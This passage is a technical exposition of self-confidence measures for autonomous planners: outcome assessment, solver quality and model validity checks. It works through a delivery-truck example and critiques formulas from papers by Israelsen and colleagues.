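3. The evaluator chooses a threshold z*, the lowest acceptable total. For the truck, z* = 0 means breaking even.
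4. The software computes the upper partial moment (UPM), which is the average amount by which runs exceed the threshold, counting runs that fall short as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, counting runs that meet the threshold as zero.
5. It divides the UPM by the LPM.
6. It maps this ratio onto a scale from −1 to 1.

In symbols, the partial moments are

$$\text{UPM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(z_i - z^*, 0), \qquad \text{LPM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(z^* - z_i, 0)$$

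and the score is

$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-k\log(\text{UPM}/\text{LPM})}} - 1 = \frac{\text{UPM}^k - \text{LPM}^k}{\text{UPM}^k + \text{LPM}^k}$$

The ratio can be anything from zero to infinity, and taking its logarithm makes a ratio of 1 give a score of 0. The constant k sets how quickly the score moves away from 0 as the ratio moves away from 1. A ratio of 5 gives 0.67 when k is 1 and 0.92 when k is 2. Israelsen and colleagues plot the curve for k = 1.

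Suppose the software simulates ten runs with a threshold of zero. In four runs, the truck delivers the doughnuts after three steps, for a total reward of 700 each. In two, it delivers after five steps, for 500 each, and in one it delivers after twelve steps, for −200. In the other three, the gang catches the truck after three steps, for −1,300 each. The UPM is 3,800 / 10 = 380 and the LPM is 4,100 / 10 = 410. The ratio is 0.93 and the score, with k = 1, is −30 / 790, or about −0.04. The truck completes seven deliveries out of ten, but the score is slightly negative because each capture falls further below the threshold than any delivery rises above it.

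When k is 1, the numerator equals the average total minus the threshold, and the denominator equals the average distance between a run's total and the threshold. The sign of the score therefore depends only on whether the average total is above or below the threshold, and its size is the gap between them as a fraction of that average distance.

The score is 1 whenever every simulated run meets the threshold, however small the margins. A truck that always beats the threshold by one point scores the same as a truck that always beats it by 900. Likewise, a truck that always misses by one point scores −1.

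### Why the planner's average is not enough

The planner computes a value V(s) for each state, so an evaluator could set a minimum for each state and call the truck competent if every value meets its minimum. Israelsen and colleagues see several problems with this. Even with one gang, the earlier network of 45 intersections has 2,025 states, and few evaluators would know the right minimum for each. Each value is also an average, so it does not show the spread of results. It combines gains with losses too, so an evaluator cannot tell whether a low value comes from frequent captures or from slow deliveries.

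The numbers are also partly arbitrary. If designers multiply every reward by ten, the truck drives as before, but every value becomes ten times larger. The outcome score does not change, as long as the evaluator multiplies the threshold by ten too. Designers often adjust rewards until the behaviour looks right, so a particular value may mean little to anyone else.

Israelsen and colleagues therefore judge the policy with a separate function called a meta-utility. The planner uses the rewards to find a policy, and the meta-utility then measures how the policy's predicted results compare with the ones the evaluator wants. Evaluators can choose this function freely because the planner does not have to optimize it. Ideally, though, it should be easy to interpret and should rank policies in the same order as the planner's values do.

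The outcome score does not always rank policies in the same order as the planner. In a one-step task with no discounting and a reward threshold of zero, a policy that always earns one point scores 1, the maximum. A policy that earns 25 or −5 points with equal probability averages ten points but scores only 0.67. The planner would choose the second policy for its higher average, although a cautious evaluator might prefer the certain point.

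### The link to prospect theory

The need for an interpretable function led Israelsen and colleagues to cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people judge uncertain results. In that theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, not as final amounts. They give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They also overweight the probability of extreme results and underweight that of average ones. Applied to the truck, the theory gives a predicted spread of results the value

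$$M = \int_{-\infty}^{l} v(z)\,\frac{d}{dz}\big[w(F(z))\big]\,dz + \int_{g}^{\infty} v(z)\,\frac{d}{dz}\big[-w(1-F(z))\big]\,dz$$

Here F(z) is the probability that a run's total reward is z or less. The function v turns each total into a felt gain or loss, and w distorts the probabilities. Totals below l are losses, and totals above g are gains. If l and g are both zero, v(z) = z, and w(p) = p, then M is the ordinary average.

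An individual dispatcher's v and w are hard to determine. Partial moments avoid this problem because they are computed directly from the simulated totals. Israelsen and colleagues note that a more general family of partial-moment measures includes the utilities of prospect theory as special cases, but these can require different formulas for gains and losses. Their own score uses the same formula for both. Like prospect theory, it measures gains and losses separately from a reference point, but it weights them equally and gives a rare disaster no extra weight beyond its size and frequency.

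### Different odds, same score

Suppose the truck's software assesses two maps with a threshold of zero. On the coin-flip map, a case Israelsen and colleagues use, a run's total reward is equally likely to be +25 or −5. The UPM is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and the LPM is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. On the nine-in-ten map, the total is +10 with 90 percent probability and −18 with 10 percent probability, so the UPM is 9 and the LPM is 1.8. The ratio of UPM to LPM is 5 on both maps, so both score 0.67.

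The odds of beating the threshold are 1 to 1 on the coin-flip map and 9 to 1 on the nine-in-ten map. Israelsen and colleagues call these odds the Omega ratio and treat them as a special case of a more general formula, which raises each gain or shortfall to a power α before averaging. With α = 0, every run counts equally however far it lands from the threshold, which gives the odds. With α = 1, the formula gives the partial moments used in the outcome score, and with α = 2, large margins count much more heavily.

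| Power α | What the ratio compares | Coin-flip map | Nine-in-ten map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chances of beating and missing the threshold | Ratio 1, score 0 | Ratio 9, score 0.80 |
| 1 | Average gain and shortfall | Ratio 5, score 0.67 | Ratio 5, score 0.67 |
| 2 | Average squared gain and shortfall | Ratio 25, score 0.92 | Ratio 2.8, score 0.47 |

The nine-in-ten map looks much better at α = 0 and much worse at α = 2. Israelsen and colleagues prefer α = 1 for general use because average gains and losses are easy to understand. They consider the odds too coarse, except when a task can only succeed or fail, or when the size of the margin does not matter.

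A dispatcher's decision may depend mainly on the odds of delivery. Suppose totals above zero are deliveries, totals below zero are captures, and the payoffs are the same as before: 10 points for a delivery, −30 for a capture and −5 for a cancelled run. Approving a run gains six points on average on the nine-in-ten map. It loses ten on average on the coin-flip map, so the dispatcher should cancel that run and lose only five. A dispatcher who sees only 0.67 for both maps can't tell which run to cancel.

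Israelsen and colleagues suggest telling such cases apart by using a higher power, setting separate thresholds for gains and losses, or computing the score at many thresholds to get a "confidence profile". At a threshold of 15, for example, the coin-flip map scores −0.33, but the nine-in-ten map scores −1 because no run can reach 15. At a threshold of −10, the coin-flip map scores 1 and the nine-in-ten map scores 0.91, because one run in ten falls short. Showing the odds next to the score may be simpler for a dispatcher who only has to approve or cancel.

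### Scores for the delivery truck

Israelsen and colleagues computed the score for the two-peaked set of 10,000 simulated runs described earlier. With a threshold of zero, it was negative.

Captures were slightly more common than deliveries. The penalty for each step also lowers the truck's total reward, so a capture leaves the total further below zero than a delivery leaves it above. If every run ended after three steps, with a total of 700 for a delivery and −1,300 for a capture, the truck would have to complete 65 percent of its deliveries to average 0.

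The same group then compared three road networks, using an optimal policy and 1,000 simulated runs on each. On the hardest, the truck could not reach its goal without being caught, and the score indicated no chance of success. The next offered a better chance of escape but few routes to the goal, so success depended on the gang moving in a helpful direction. Confidence was higher but still poor. The easiest network had several escape routes and several paths to the goal, and the score rose considerably. Since the policy was optimal each time, the differences in score came from the road networks.

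As Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge, these scores mostly measure how quickly the truck reaches its goal, not how well it evades the gang. A truck that evades the gang for 30 steps and then delivers its load totals −2,000, while one caught after three steps totals −1,300. A very late delivery therefore scores lower than a quick capture, though most bakers would prefer the late delivery. Designers could remove the penalty for each step, but the right threshold would then be less clear.

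### Generalized outcome assessment

Generalized outcome assessment avoids this problem because evaluators can rank the results directly. They sort all possible results into classes that do not overlap, then number the classes from worst to best. The threshold z* is now the lowest acceptable class. If P(z) is the share of simulated runs that end in class z, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\text{UPM}}{\text{LPM}} = \frac{\sum_{z \ge z^*}(z - z^* + 1)\,P(z)}{\sum_{z < z^*}(z^* - z)\,P(z)}$$

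The software can turn this ratio into a score with the same formula as before. For instance, the earlier truck arrives within six steps in 50 percent of runs, later in 30 percent and not at all in 20 percent. Capture is class 1, late arrival is class 2 and arrival on time is class 3.

A baker who accepts late deliveries sets the threshold at 2. The UPM is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.3 and the LPM is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, which gives a score of 0.73. A clinic that needs its supplies on time sets the threshold at 3, so the UPM is 0.5, the LPM is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7, and the score is −0.17.

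The clinic's case also shows why the formula adds 1 to each margin in the UPM. Without the added 1, a run that only just reaches the lowest acceptable class would contribute nothing to the UPM. The clinic's UPM would then be zero and its score −1, although the truck arrives on time in half of its runs.

The formula gives every step between classes equal weight, so the score depends on how finely the evaluator divides the results. Suppose the clinic splits late arrivals into slightly late and very late, each with 15 percent of runs. Capture is now three classes below the threshold instead of two. The LPM rises to 1.05 and the score falls to −0.35, although the truck's results are the same.

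Evaluators can rank almost anything that a simulation can record. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, give the example of a user who wants a robot to finish within 60 seconds, so 65 seconds ranks below the threshold and 45 seconds above it. In 2023, Conlon and colleagues suggested counting the craters a robot hits or the packages it delivers. The software can also score each kind of result separately, so a dispatcher could see one score for arrival time and another for evading the gang.

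A machine can also use the scores to choose its own tasks. In the 2023 work, a simulated robot had to deliver cargo to one of three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid containing craters and dust zones. It scored each destination and headed for the one with the highest score. When its map was accurate, it completed significantly more deliveries over 100 attempts than a robot that picked destinations at random, so the scores were good enough to pick out easier destinations. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft with several targets to observe, and found that the scores reflected changes in its ability to complete the mission.

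### Five words for a score

A dispatcher may not know how to interpret a score of 0.67, so researchers often convert the number into words. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". A robot would report, for example, that it had "good confidence" in reaching its goal. The 2024 article used the same labels but scored from 0 to 1 and set different cutoffs between them. The last column of the table converts the 2024 article's ranges to the scale from −1 to 1.

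| Label | 2022 range (−1 to 1) | 2024 range (0 to 1) | 2024 range converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | Below −0.75 | Below 0.25 | Below −0.5 |
| Bad | −0.75 to −0.25 | 0.25 to 0.4 | −0.5 to −0.2 |
| Fair | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Good | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.6 to 0.75 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Very good | Above 0.75 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.5 |

A score of 0.67 is "good" under the 2022 ranges and "very good" under the 2024 ranges. With k = 1, the UPM must be seven times the LPM to reach "very good" under the 2022 ranges, but only three times under the 2024 ranges.

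The 2022 paper omits the logarithm from the score formula, so the formula covers only half of the scale. With a threshold of zero, it gives no score below 0 if shortfalls count as negative numbers, and none above 0 if they count as positive. The robots in the experiment reported both "very bad" and "good" confidence, so their software presumably used a different formula. The 2024 article also omits the logarithm, and its formula cannot give a score below 0.5. The 2025 journal paper by Israelsen and colleagues includes the logarithm, and its formula covers the whole scale. The worked examples above use that version.

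Users can also read the labels as odds of success, which the score does not measure. The 2022 paper describes "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of the user's expectations. But the coin-flip map has exactly equal chances and scores 0.67, which is "good". A dispatcher could reasonably take "good confidence" to mean that the truck will probably deliver, when it fails half the time. In 2023 Conlon and colleagues suggested labels from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", which resemble probabilities even more closely and would fit the odds of success better than the outcome score.

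### Costs and limits

Researchers have run 10 simulations per assessment in the 2024 article, 100 in the 2022 experiment, and 10,000 for the truck's histogram. With few runs, the software can easily miss a rare failure. If the gang catches a truck in 10 percent of runs, with the same totals of 700 and −1,300, the score should be 0.66. But there is a 35 percent chance that ten runs will include no capture, which would give a score of 1.

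Israelsen and colleagues expect simulating more runs to take less time than finding the policy. That is plausible for a truck on a small network, but less reassuring when each run needs a detailed physical simulation. In Conlon and colleagues' 2024 experiments, simulating ten runs took 46 seconds on average. The robot had 60 seconds to finish its drive, not counting assessment time. At the same rate, 100 runs would take nearly eight minutes, which might be acceptable before departure but would be a serious obstacle to updating the score during the drive.

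The choice of threshold can matter as much as the truck's ability. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −5 on the coin-flip map raises the score from 0.67 to 1, because no run then falls short. Conlon and colleagues fixed the threshold at zero in 2022, though they expected users to set it in real operations. Users would then need to know what a total of zero means in practice, which is easier when the threshold is a time or a number of packages. A score reported without its threshold is hard to interpret, and a vendor could make almost any machine look competent by choosing a low threshold.

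Finally, the method needs a simulator. The truck's software can use the same model that it plans with. In the 2023 experiment, the robot's simulator was a copy of its environment, except for obstacles the robot did not know about. Real robots rarely have a simulator that accurate. Designers can train a neural network as the simulator instead, but they then have to check its forecasts against real results, for example with the Brier score, which measures error in stated probabilities. Simulating more runs will not correct a mistake in the simulator, such as a gang that rides too slowly, because every run will contain the same mistake.

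## Solver quality without a known best plan

The outcome score evaluates only the truck's current policy, so it does not show whether another planner would have done better on the same map. The truck can't find out by comparing its policy with the optimal one, because it uses an approximate policy only when it doesn't have the optimal one.

Israelsen and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2018 and kept it, with small changes, in their 2025 paper. They wanted a measure that reflects how well a solver handles a given task, works for different kinds of solvers, and extends to tasks that are new to the solver, such as one with a different road network.

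### What to compare

Two policies for the same delivery can be hard to compare directly. Value iteration gives an action for each of the 2,025 states on the 45-intersection network, while tree search computes actions only for states the truck might soon reach.

One way to judge solvers is to compare the values they assign to each state. In theory a state has the same best value whichever solver computes it, so if solvers disagree, at least one is wrong. But this comparison doesn't work when the solvers consider different states or divide the task into states differently. Another option is to measure coverage, the share of states and actions that a policy deals with, but coverage is a weak indicator of quality. Value iteration that stops too early may still send the truck towards the gang even though it covers every state, and a well-tuned tree search may deliver the load despite covering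 very few.

Israelsen and colleagues therefore compare the reward distributions that the two policies produce. Software can simulate any policy and add up its rewards, whatever kind of solver produced it. The simulations take time, but outcome assessment needs the same runs.

### How tree search plans

The truck in these experiments plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which works out one decision at a time. Starting from the present positions of the truck and the gang, the search goes through these steps:

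1. It picks an action to try.
2. It simulates what happens next, then picks another action, and continues for a fixed number of actions while adding up the rewards.
3. It uses the total to update its estimate of every action it tried along the way.
4. It repeats this until it has used up its simulations or its time, then chooses the first action with the highest estimate.

In step 1 the search has to balance actions that look good against actions it has hardly tried. A common rule is to pick the action with the highest value of

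$$\bar{Q}(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}}$$

Here the first term is the average total so far after action a, n is the number of simulations from this state, n_a is how many of them tried a, and c is the exploration constant. Suppose after 100 simulations, turning left has an average of 400 from 60 tries and turning right has an average of 100 from 10 tries. If c is 1,000, left scores 677 and right scores 779, so the search tries right again. If c is 10, left scores far higher, and the search may keep choosing it even if right is better.

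The other two settings are the number of simulations and the depth, which is the number of actions each simulation covers. If the customer is eight intersections away, a search of depth five never simulates an arrival. Unless designers give it an estimate of what happens after those five actions, it can tell safe routes from dangerous ones but not quick routes from slow ones. With suitable settings and enough time, tree search can get arbitrarily close to the optimal policy. An experimenter can also make the planner worse by changing a number, so it is convenient for testing a measure of solver quality.

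### A stand-in for the best planner

Israelsen and colleagues replace the unknown optimal policy with the trusted solver, the stronger reference planner described earlier. They call the planner in use the candidate solver. The trusted solver could be value iteration on a small network, or a deep tree search with many simulations. They compare this to how people often judge their own limits reasonably well without knowing the best way to do a task.

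If the truck had to run the trusted solver on every new map, it could just as well follow that solver's policy. To avoid this, Israelsen and colleagues borrowed an idea from empirical hardness models, which Kevin Leyton-Brown and colleagues developed to predict how long an algorithm will take on a particular problem. Theory gives bounds on how running time grows with problem size, but two problems of equal size can take very different times. An empirical hardness model learns from the measurable features of solved problems and the time each took, then estimates the time for a new one.

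Solver quality uses the same idea to predict rewards instead of running times. The expensive part happens in advance:

1. Engineers choose a trusted solver and a set of training tasks.
2. The trusted solver finds a policy for each task.
3. The software simulates each policy many times and records the total rewards.
4. A surrogate model, which can be a neural network or any other statistical model that makes predictions, learns to predict the average and standard deviation of those totals from features of the task.

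When the truck later gets a new map, the calculation is much cheaper:

1. The candidate solver plans the delivery, and the software simulates its policy to find the average and standard deviation of its total reward.
2. The surrogate predicts the average and standard deviation the trusted solver would have had.
3. The software compares the two and converts the difference into a score.

### From two reward distributions to one score

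The comparison uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. If both are bell curves (Gaussian distributions), with means μ_c and μ_t and standard deviations σ_c and σ_t for the candidate and trusted solvers, the squared distance is

$$H^2 = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_c\sigma_t}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_t^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{1}{4}\,\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_t)^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

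The distance alone is not enough. It has no direction, so a much better solver and a much worse one could be equally far from the trusted solver. It also ignores the scale of the task. Suppose the trusted solver's reward averages 1 and the candidate's averages 2, and both vary very little. The curves hardly overlap, so the distance is almost 1. But if rewards on other maps run from −1,000 to 1,000, the two solvers are practically equal.

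The margin between the solvers therefore combines the distance with the direction and relative size of the gap between the means:

$$M = \text{sgn}(\mu_c-\mu_t)\,\sqrt{\frac{|\mu_c-\mu_t|}{r_H-r_L}}\;H$$

The sign is positive when the candidate has the higher mean. The numbers r_H and r_L are the highest and lowest total rewards in the surrogate's training data. Israelsen and colleagues chose the square root by trial, after finding in 2018 that the plain fraction gave poor results. They suggested user studies to find the best exponent.

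The final score uses the scale from 0 to 2 mentioned earlier, on which 1 means that the two planners are equally good and higher scores mean a better candidate. A formula that produces such a scale is

$$S = \frac{2}{1+e^{-5M}}$$

Both formulas differ from those in the 2025 paper, which appear to contain two mistakes. That paper defines the gap as the trusted solver's mean minus the candidate's, so a better candidate would score below 1, which contradicts the paper's own description of the scale. The 2018 paper correctly subtracts the trusted solver's mean from the candidate's.

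The other mistake, which appears in both papers, is dividing M by 5 instead of multiplying it by 5. Israelsen and colleagues explain that the 5 makes the score level off near its limits when M is about 1 or −1. Multiplying gives scores of 1.99 and 0.01 at those values, while dividing gives 1.10 and 0.90. With division, no score can fall outside 0.90 to 1.10 unless the gap between the means is larger than the reward range. Yet both papers report scores well outside that band, including 0.667 for an invented candidate solver that is slightly worse than its reference. With division, that score would require a gap in means about 12 times the entire reward range. The software that produced the scores probably multiplied by 5, since that fits the explanation and makes the reported scores plausible.

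Suppose the trusted solver averages 0 and the candidate averages −500, both with a standard deviation of 500, and the reward range is 4,000. The squared Hellinger distance is 1 − e^(−0.125), or about 0.12, so H is 0.34. The gap is 500 / 4,000 = 0.125 of the range, and its square root is 0.35. M is therefore −0.12. Multiplying M by 5 gives a score of 0.71, which indicates a moderately weaker planner. Dividing M by 5 instead gives 0.99, and also using the 2025 paper's sign gives 1.01. An engineer who copied the 2025 formula would therefore tell the dispatcher that the weaker planner was very slightly better than the reference.

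### Search depth on two maps

Israelsen and colleagues tested the score on two road networks, one with 13 intersections and one with 45. The truck reached the intersection it steered for with probability 0.7. The reward was 2,000 for a delivery, −2,000 if the gang caught the truck and −200 for every step on the road. For each network, they picked one tree search as the trusted solver and compared it with searches of other depths. They simulated every solver directly, so these two experiments did not need the surrogate.

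| | Small map | Large map |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 13 | 45 |
| Depths tested | 1 to 10 | 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 28 |
| Simulations per decision | 100 | 1,000 |
| Depth of the trusted solver | 9 | 25 |
| About as good as the trusted solver | 6 to 10 | 22 and 28 |
| Much worse | 1 to 3 | 7 and 10, among others |

The most useful result is that a search depth that is good enough on the small network fails on the large one. A truck company that tested its planner at depth 9 on the small network would have found no problem. On the large network, searches at depths 7 and 10 did very poorly, even with ten times as many simulations per decision. Israelsen and colleagues did not test depth 9 there, but it would presumably have done poorly too. The exploration constant and the discount factor also differed between the two experiments, so size may not explain the whole difference.

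A dispatcher who had watched the truck succeed on the small map could not easily predict this. If the software had a reference for the larger map, the score would fall there and serve as a warning.

On the large map, Israelsen and colleagues point out that the depth-1 search, which scored 0.83, did better than some deeper ones. Their tentative explanation, which is plausible, is that a depth-1 search detects too little danger to make the truck hesitate, while searches of depth 4 to 19 detect enough to make it wait and keep losing 200 points a step. Ranking planners by depth would put depth 19 far above depth 1, so the score has to come from simulated results.

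### Scores with a surrogate

Two further experiments on the small map used a surrogate to predict the trusted solver's rewards. In both, the trusted solver had depth 8 and the candidates had depths 3 and 1. The first experiment varied how reliably the truck went where it steered.

| Candidate | Truck goes where it steers 25% of the time | Truck goes where it steers 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
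| Depth 3 | Slightly better than the trusted solver | Slightly worse |
| Depth 1 | Moderately worse | Much worse |

This is likely because planning far ahead helps less when the truck seldom follows the plan. The second experiment also varied the exploration constant. At the two settings that Israelsen and colleagues picked out, the depth-3 search was slightly worse than the trusted solver, while the depth-1 search was slightly better at one and moderately worse at the other.

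Engineers can also use a surrogate before they put a truck on the road. Here it predicted that the trusted solver would do best when steering was almost perfectly reliable and the exploration constant was high. Results became erratic when the truck went in the intended direction less than 90 percent of the time. Below 65 percent, tuning the exploration constant seemed to help little. A company whose trucks often miss their turns might decide to change another setting or use a different kind of solver.

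An appendix to the 2025 paper describes how the group trained a surrogate. They generated 500 random road networks with 8 to 35 intersections and discarded 159 of them because the roads were too dense for people to follow or the truck started right next to its destination or the gang. They ran the trusted solver on the remaining 341 and trained two small neural networks on its results, one to predict the average reward and the other to predict its spread.

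The appendix does not match the experiments above. It gives the trusted solver a depth of 3 instead of 8 and a penalty of 200 per step instead of 100. Its surrogate has only two inputs, the number of intersections and the reliability of the truck's steering, so its predictions could not have changed with the exploration constant. The experiments probably used a different surrogate, perhaps the one from 2018.

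For each of the 341 networks, the group also computed the two self-confidence scores, outcome assessment and solver quality, and simulated one delivery. Deliveries succeeded more often where both scores were high. The group had settled on the formulas before making this comparison, so it had not tuned the scores to produce this result. But according to the appendix, the trusted solver also planned these deliveries. If so, solver quality should have been 1 on every network, and its variation must have come from the surrogate's errors. A high score would then mean that a network was easier than the surrogate expected, which is not what solver quality is supposed to measure.

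### Where the score can mislead

Much of the method's weakness comes from the surrogate. A surrogate given only the number of intersections and the reliability of the steering has to make the same prediction for every 20-intersection map with the same steering, even though the destination may be three intersections away on one map and ten on another. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that distance and road layout probably matter, and that the surrogate's prediction error was high and fell little during training. They argue that this is less serious than it looks, because the rewards of candidate and trusted solvers often differ considerably.

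This defence works only when the difference between the solvers is larger than the surrogate's error. In the example above, suppose the surrogate predicts an average of 0 because that is typical for maps of this size, but this map is unusually hard and the trusted solver would also have averaged −500. The candidate is as good as the trusted solver but still scores 0.71. The dispatcher would wrongly think that the truck needed more time to plan.

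A surrogate is even less reliable on maps unlike those it learned from. For example, the 45-intersection network is outside the appendix's range of 8 to 35, and an ordinary neural network will produce a prediction for it without indicating that the prediction may be unreliable. In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues recommended that the surrogate also estimate its own uncertainty. Their later paper suggests models that can do this, such as the Gaussian processes mentioned earlier, but they have not tested them here.

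The reward range also comes from the training data, and runs from the lowest reward to the highest. One training run in which the truck wandered for a very long time could widen the range in the example from 4,000 to 16,000. The score would then rise from 0.71 to 0.85, even though neither planner had changed.

The trusted solver may itself be weak. In 2018 the group required only that it be a reference, and noted that it would probably do very badly on some tasks. A candidate scores 1 whether it matches a bad planner or an excellent one. No candidate can have a higher average reward than an optimal solver, so a score clearly above 1 suggests that the trusted solver was suboptimal on that task or that the surrogate underestimated its reward. The depth-3 solver in the appendix is a questionable choice because a depth-3 search did much worse than a depth-9 search in the small-map experiment.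 The group chose it because it coped best with a wide variety of maps on modest computing power. Even a better trusted solver would not reveal errors in a world model that it shares with the candidate.

The bell curves are a further simplification, because the truck's total rewards often form two clusters. The earlier truck was equally likely to total 700 or −1,300, but a bell curve would make totals near the average of −300 the most likely, though no run ends there. Israelsen and colleagues accept that the fit is sometimes poor, but find that a bell curve usually captures enough. They also give a version of the Hellinger distance that compares histograms, which can have any number of peaks.

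The margin formula causes a related problem that histograms would not solve. Suppose the trusted solver produces the truck just described, which delivers half its loads, and the candidate produces a more cautious one. With the rewards from the basic example, the cautious truck arrives after ten steps in 90 percent of runs, for a total of 0, and is caught after 20 steps in the other 10 percent, for −3,000. Its average is also −300. Because the means are equal, M is zero and the score is exactly 1, however different the two distributions are. The dispatcher would conclude that the solvers are equally good, although the candidate's truck delivers nine loads in ten and the trusted solver's only five.

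The formula also treats unpredictability inconsistently. If the candidate in the first example had a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 500, its score would drop from 0.71 to 0.67, which seems reasonable for a planner that is both worse and more erratic. But if it averaged 500 points more than the trusted solver instead of 500 less, the same increase in spread would raise its score from 1.29 to 1.33. The Hellinger distance measures how much the two solvers' results differ, not which solver is better, so a large enough difference in spread moves the score further above 1 when the candidate's average is higher and further below 1 when it is lower. A cautious dispatcher would want erratic results to lower the score in both cases.

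The experiments also did not test one of the original requirements. All the solvers were tree searches with different settings, so the results do not show how the score behaves when the candidate and the trusted solver are of different kinds. Israelsen and colleagues do not consider this a limitation, because the formula uses only rewards. However, it uses only the average and standard deviation of each reward distribution, and different kinds of solver may produce distributions with different shapes.

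## Model validity, user intent and past experience

Outcome assessment and solver quality are measured without questioning the truck's model. Model validity, alignment with user intent and past experience concern whether the model itself is good, which running it again can't establish. The evidence must come from records of real runs, answers from the user or the history of other robots.

Researchers have working tests for model validity and for one half of alignment, though they built most of them for purposes other than telling a user how confident a machine is. Tests for the other half of alignment and for past experience were still proposals when Israelsen and colleagues reviewed them in 2025.

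### Checking a model against a log

The truck can record its state, action and reward at every step. Model validity can then be measured as goodness of fit, meaning how plausible it is that the truck's model would produce such a log. If the log uses the same states, actions and rewards as the model, only the transition probabilities remain to check. The truck doesn't have to drive well for this test, which only checks what follows each action.

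Suppose the model gives the truck a 0.7 chance of reaching the intersection it steers for and a 0.15 chance of ending up at each of the two other neighbouring intersections. The table shows an invented log for one intersection, with the model's predicted counts in brackets.

| Truck steers | Attempts | Arrives north | Arrives east | Arrives south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 69 (70) | 17 (15) | 14 (15) |
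| East | 40 | 15 (6) | 19 (28) | 6 (6) |
| South | 0 | – | – | – |

Pearson's chi-square statistic measures the mismatch in each row, where O is an observed count and E a predicted one:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

The first row gives 0.35. The second gives 81/6 + 81/28 + 0, or about 16.4. With three possible destinations, a correct model produces a value above 6 only about one time in twenty, and 16.4 or more about three times in 10,000. The model is fine for steering north and almost certainly wrong for steering east, perhaps because of a badly marked junction. The third row gives no result.

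The textbook version of this test assumes independent trials, but a truck's next action depends on what has just happened to it. In *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains*, Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2025) proved that the test still works on long logs when actions depend on the whole history, provided the truck keeps returning to every combination of state and action and the influence of the past fades fast enough. They also proved that if the truck stops visiting some combination, no method of estimating its probabilities can support a test of this kind, however long the log grows. A truck that always avoids one road therefore never collects the evidence to check the model of that road, even though it may need the road in an emergency.

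The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. The network with 45 intersections has 2,025 states with up to five actions in each, or as many as 10,125 combinations. A common rule of thumb requires a predicted count of at least five for every destination, which takes 34 attempts per combination when the rarest destination has a probability of 0.15. Covering every combination would therefore take up to about 344,000 logged steps, even if the truck spread them evenly. Engineers could pool the data by assuming that steering works the same way everywhere, but pooling would hide the one bad junction.

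Passing the test is also weak evidence when the log is short. If the truck reaches its intended intersection in five of ten attempts, the 0.7 model still passes, because a truck with a true success rate of 0.7 would do that badly about 15 percent of the time. With 100,000 attempts, however, the test would reject the 0.7 model if the true rate were 0.69, an error too small to give a dispatcher reason to distrust the model. The competence standard for model validity should therefore specify how large an error matters, as well as how unlikely the data must be to reject the model.

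Some models have no explicit table of transition probabilities to test, because the probabilities may exist only inside a simulator or a neural network. Israelsen and colleagues regard goodness of fit in such cases as an open problem. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) offers a partial substitute by comparing the sequences of states that a fixed policy visits now with those it visited earlier, without estimating any probabilities. This can reveal that the world has changed, but not that the model was wrong from the start. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) provides a test of whether an MDP has a simple linear structure that many learning algorithms assume. The test updates its evidence at each step, so the software need not collect a log of fixed length before rejecting a false assumption.

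The clearest working example is the planning agent in *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (Karia, Verma and colleagues, 2024), which applies Pearson's test to the effects of its own actions. In the paper's running example, a warehouse robot has a model that predicts its gripper will fail to pick up a box 10 percent of the time. If a spill makes the gripper more slippery, the failures stop fitting the model, so the agent marks that part of the model as unreliable and runs experiments to relearn it. On simulated benchmark tasks with changing rules, the agent needed far fewer steps than standard learning methods. It uses the test result only to repair its model, but a designer could turn the same statistic into a reported confidence score. Conlon and colleagues' exploring robots come closer to such a report, with a measure of how surprising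 new observations are.

### Before there is a log

None of these tests can run before a truck's first delivery on a new road network, which is when the dispatcher most wants an answer. Israelsen and colleagues suggest two substitutes.

One way to assess a model's validity is to check that it contains usable actions. For example, software could verify that from every starting position the truck has some sequence of turns that escapes the gang with a probability of at least 0.9. If it doesn't, escape may be hard on that map, or the model may be too coarse. A model that moves the truck and the gang only once every ten minutes might leave out a side street that a real truck could use in two minutes. But this check compares the model with a requirement, not with the world, so a model that makes the gang too slow would pass more easily than an accurate one.

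The other is to measure the gap between simulation and reality somewhere else. If the simulated truck crosses a block in 30 seconds and the real one takes 36 on a test track, the software can slow the simulated truck down before predicting anything about the new city. This helps with whatever carries over from the track, such as acceleration and braking, but not with a gang that nobody has met yet.

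### Correctness: does the reward rank runs as the user does?

Israelsen and colleagues divide alignment with user intent into correctness (whether the model's preferences match the user's) and coverage (whether the model contains everything relevant to the task). Most research on checking a machine's objectives deals only with correctness and assumes coverage.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a short "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot. They call a robot's policy π′ aligned to within ε if, judged by the human's reward function R, it never falls more than ε short of the best possible value:

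$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi'}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Exact alignment means ε = 0. The robot's rewards need not equal the human's, as long as they lead to equally good choices.

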